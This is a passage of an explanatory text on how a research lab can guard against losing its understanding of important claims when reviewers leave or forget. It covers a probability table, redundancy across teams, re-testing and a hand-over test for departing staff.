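| Who understands each claim | Chance that all of them leave | Claims uncovered, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 8 |
| Two people, independent | 4% | 1.6 |
| Two people on the same team, with the shared risk | 11.1% | 4.4 |
| Three people on the same team, with the shared risk | 10.1% | 4.0 |
| Two people who always leave together | 20% | 8 |

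Adding a third person from the same team hardly helps. Choosing the second person from another team, ideally one with a different manager and budget, is much better because it brings the lab closer to the independent case.

The averages also don't show how the losses are distributed. If the same two people cover all 40 claims, an average loss of 1.6 claims comes from a 4% chance of losing all 40 at once. Spreading the claims over several pairs doesn't change the average in the independent case, but it makes losing them all much less likely.

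Forgetting adds to these losses. If 30% of the reviewers who stay would fail a re-test, a claim with one reviewer has a 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44% chance of being uncovered after a year, so about 18 of the 40 claims would be uncovered. With two independent reviewers per claim, about 8 would be. The 30% is a guess, and a lab would have to replace it with its own re-test results.

A second person can rely on the first person's verification, so they need about five hours per claim instead of the usual six. Covering all 40 claims would take 200 hours, half the lab's monthly total. Covering ten claims that the conclusions depend on would take 50 hours, which the lab has time for.

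When somebody resigns, the lab should give their successor a *hand-over test* before the person's last day. This is the usual test of understanding for each load-bearing claim, but the person leaving asks the questions, since they know best where a newcomer will go wrong. If nobody passes the test for a claim, its current grade drops to U0 on the day the person leaves, and the lab tells whoever relies on the claim.

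A month's notice may be too short to train a departing reviewer's successor. If the departing reviewer was the only person who understood all 40 claims, the successor would need 200 hours to learn them, but each reviewer has only about 133 hours a month. If a second person already understands the claims, that person only needs a re-test, and the lab can take longer to train someone new.
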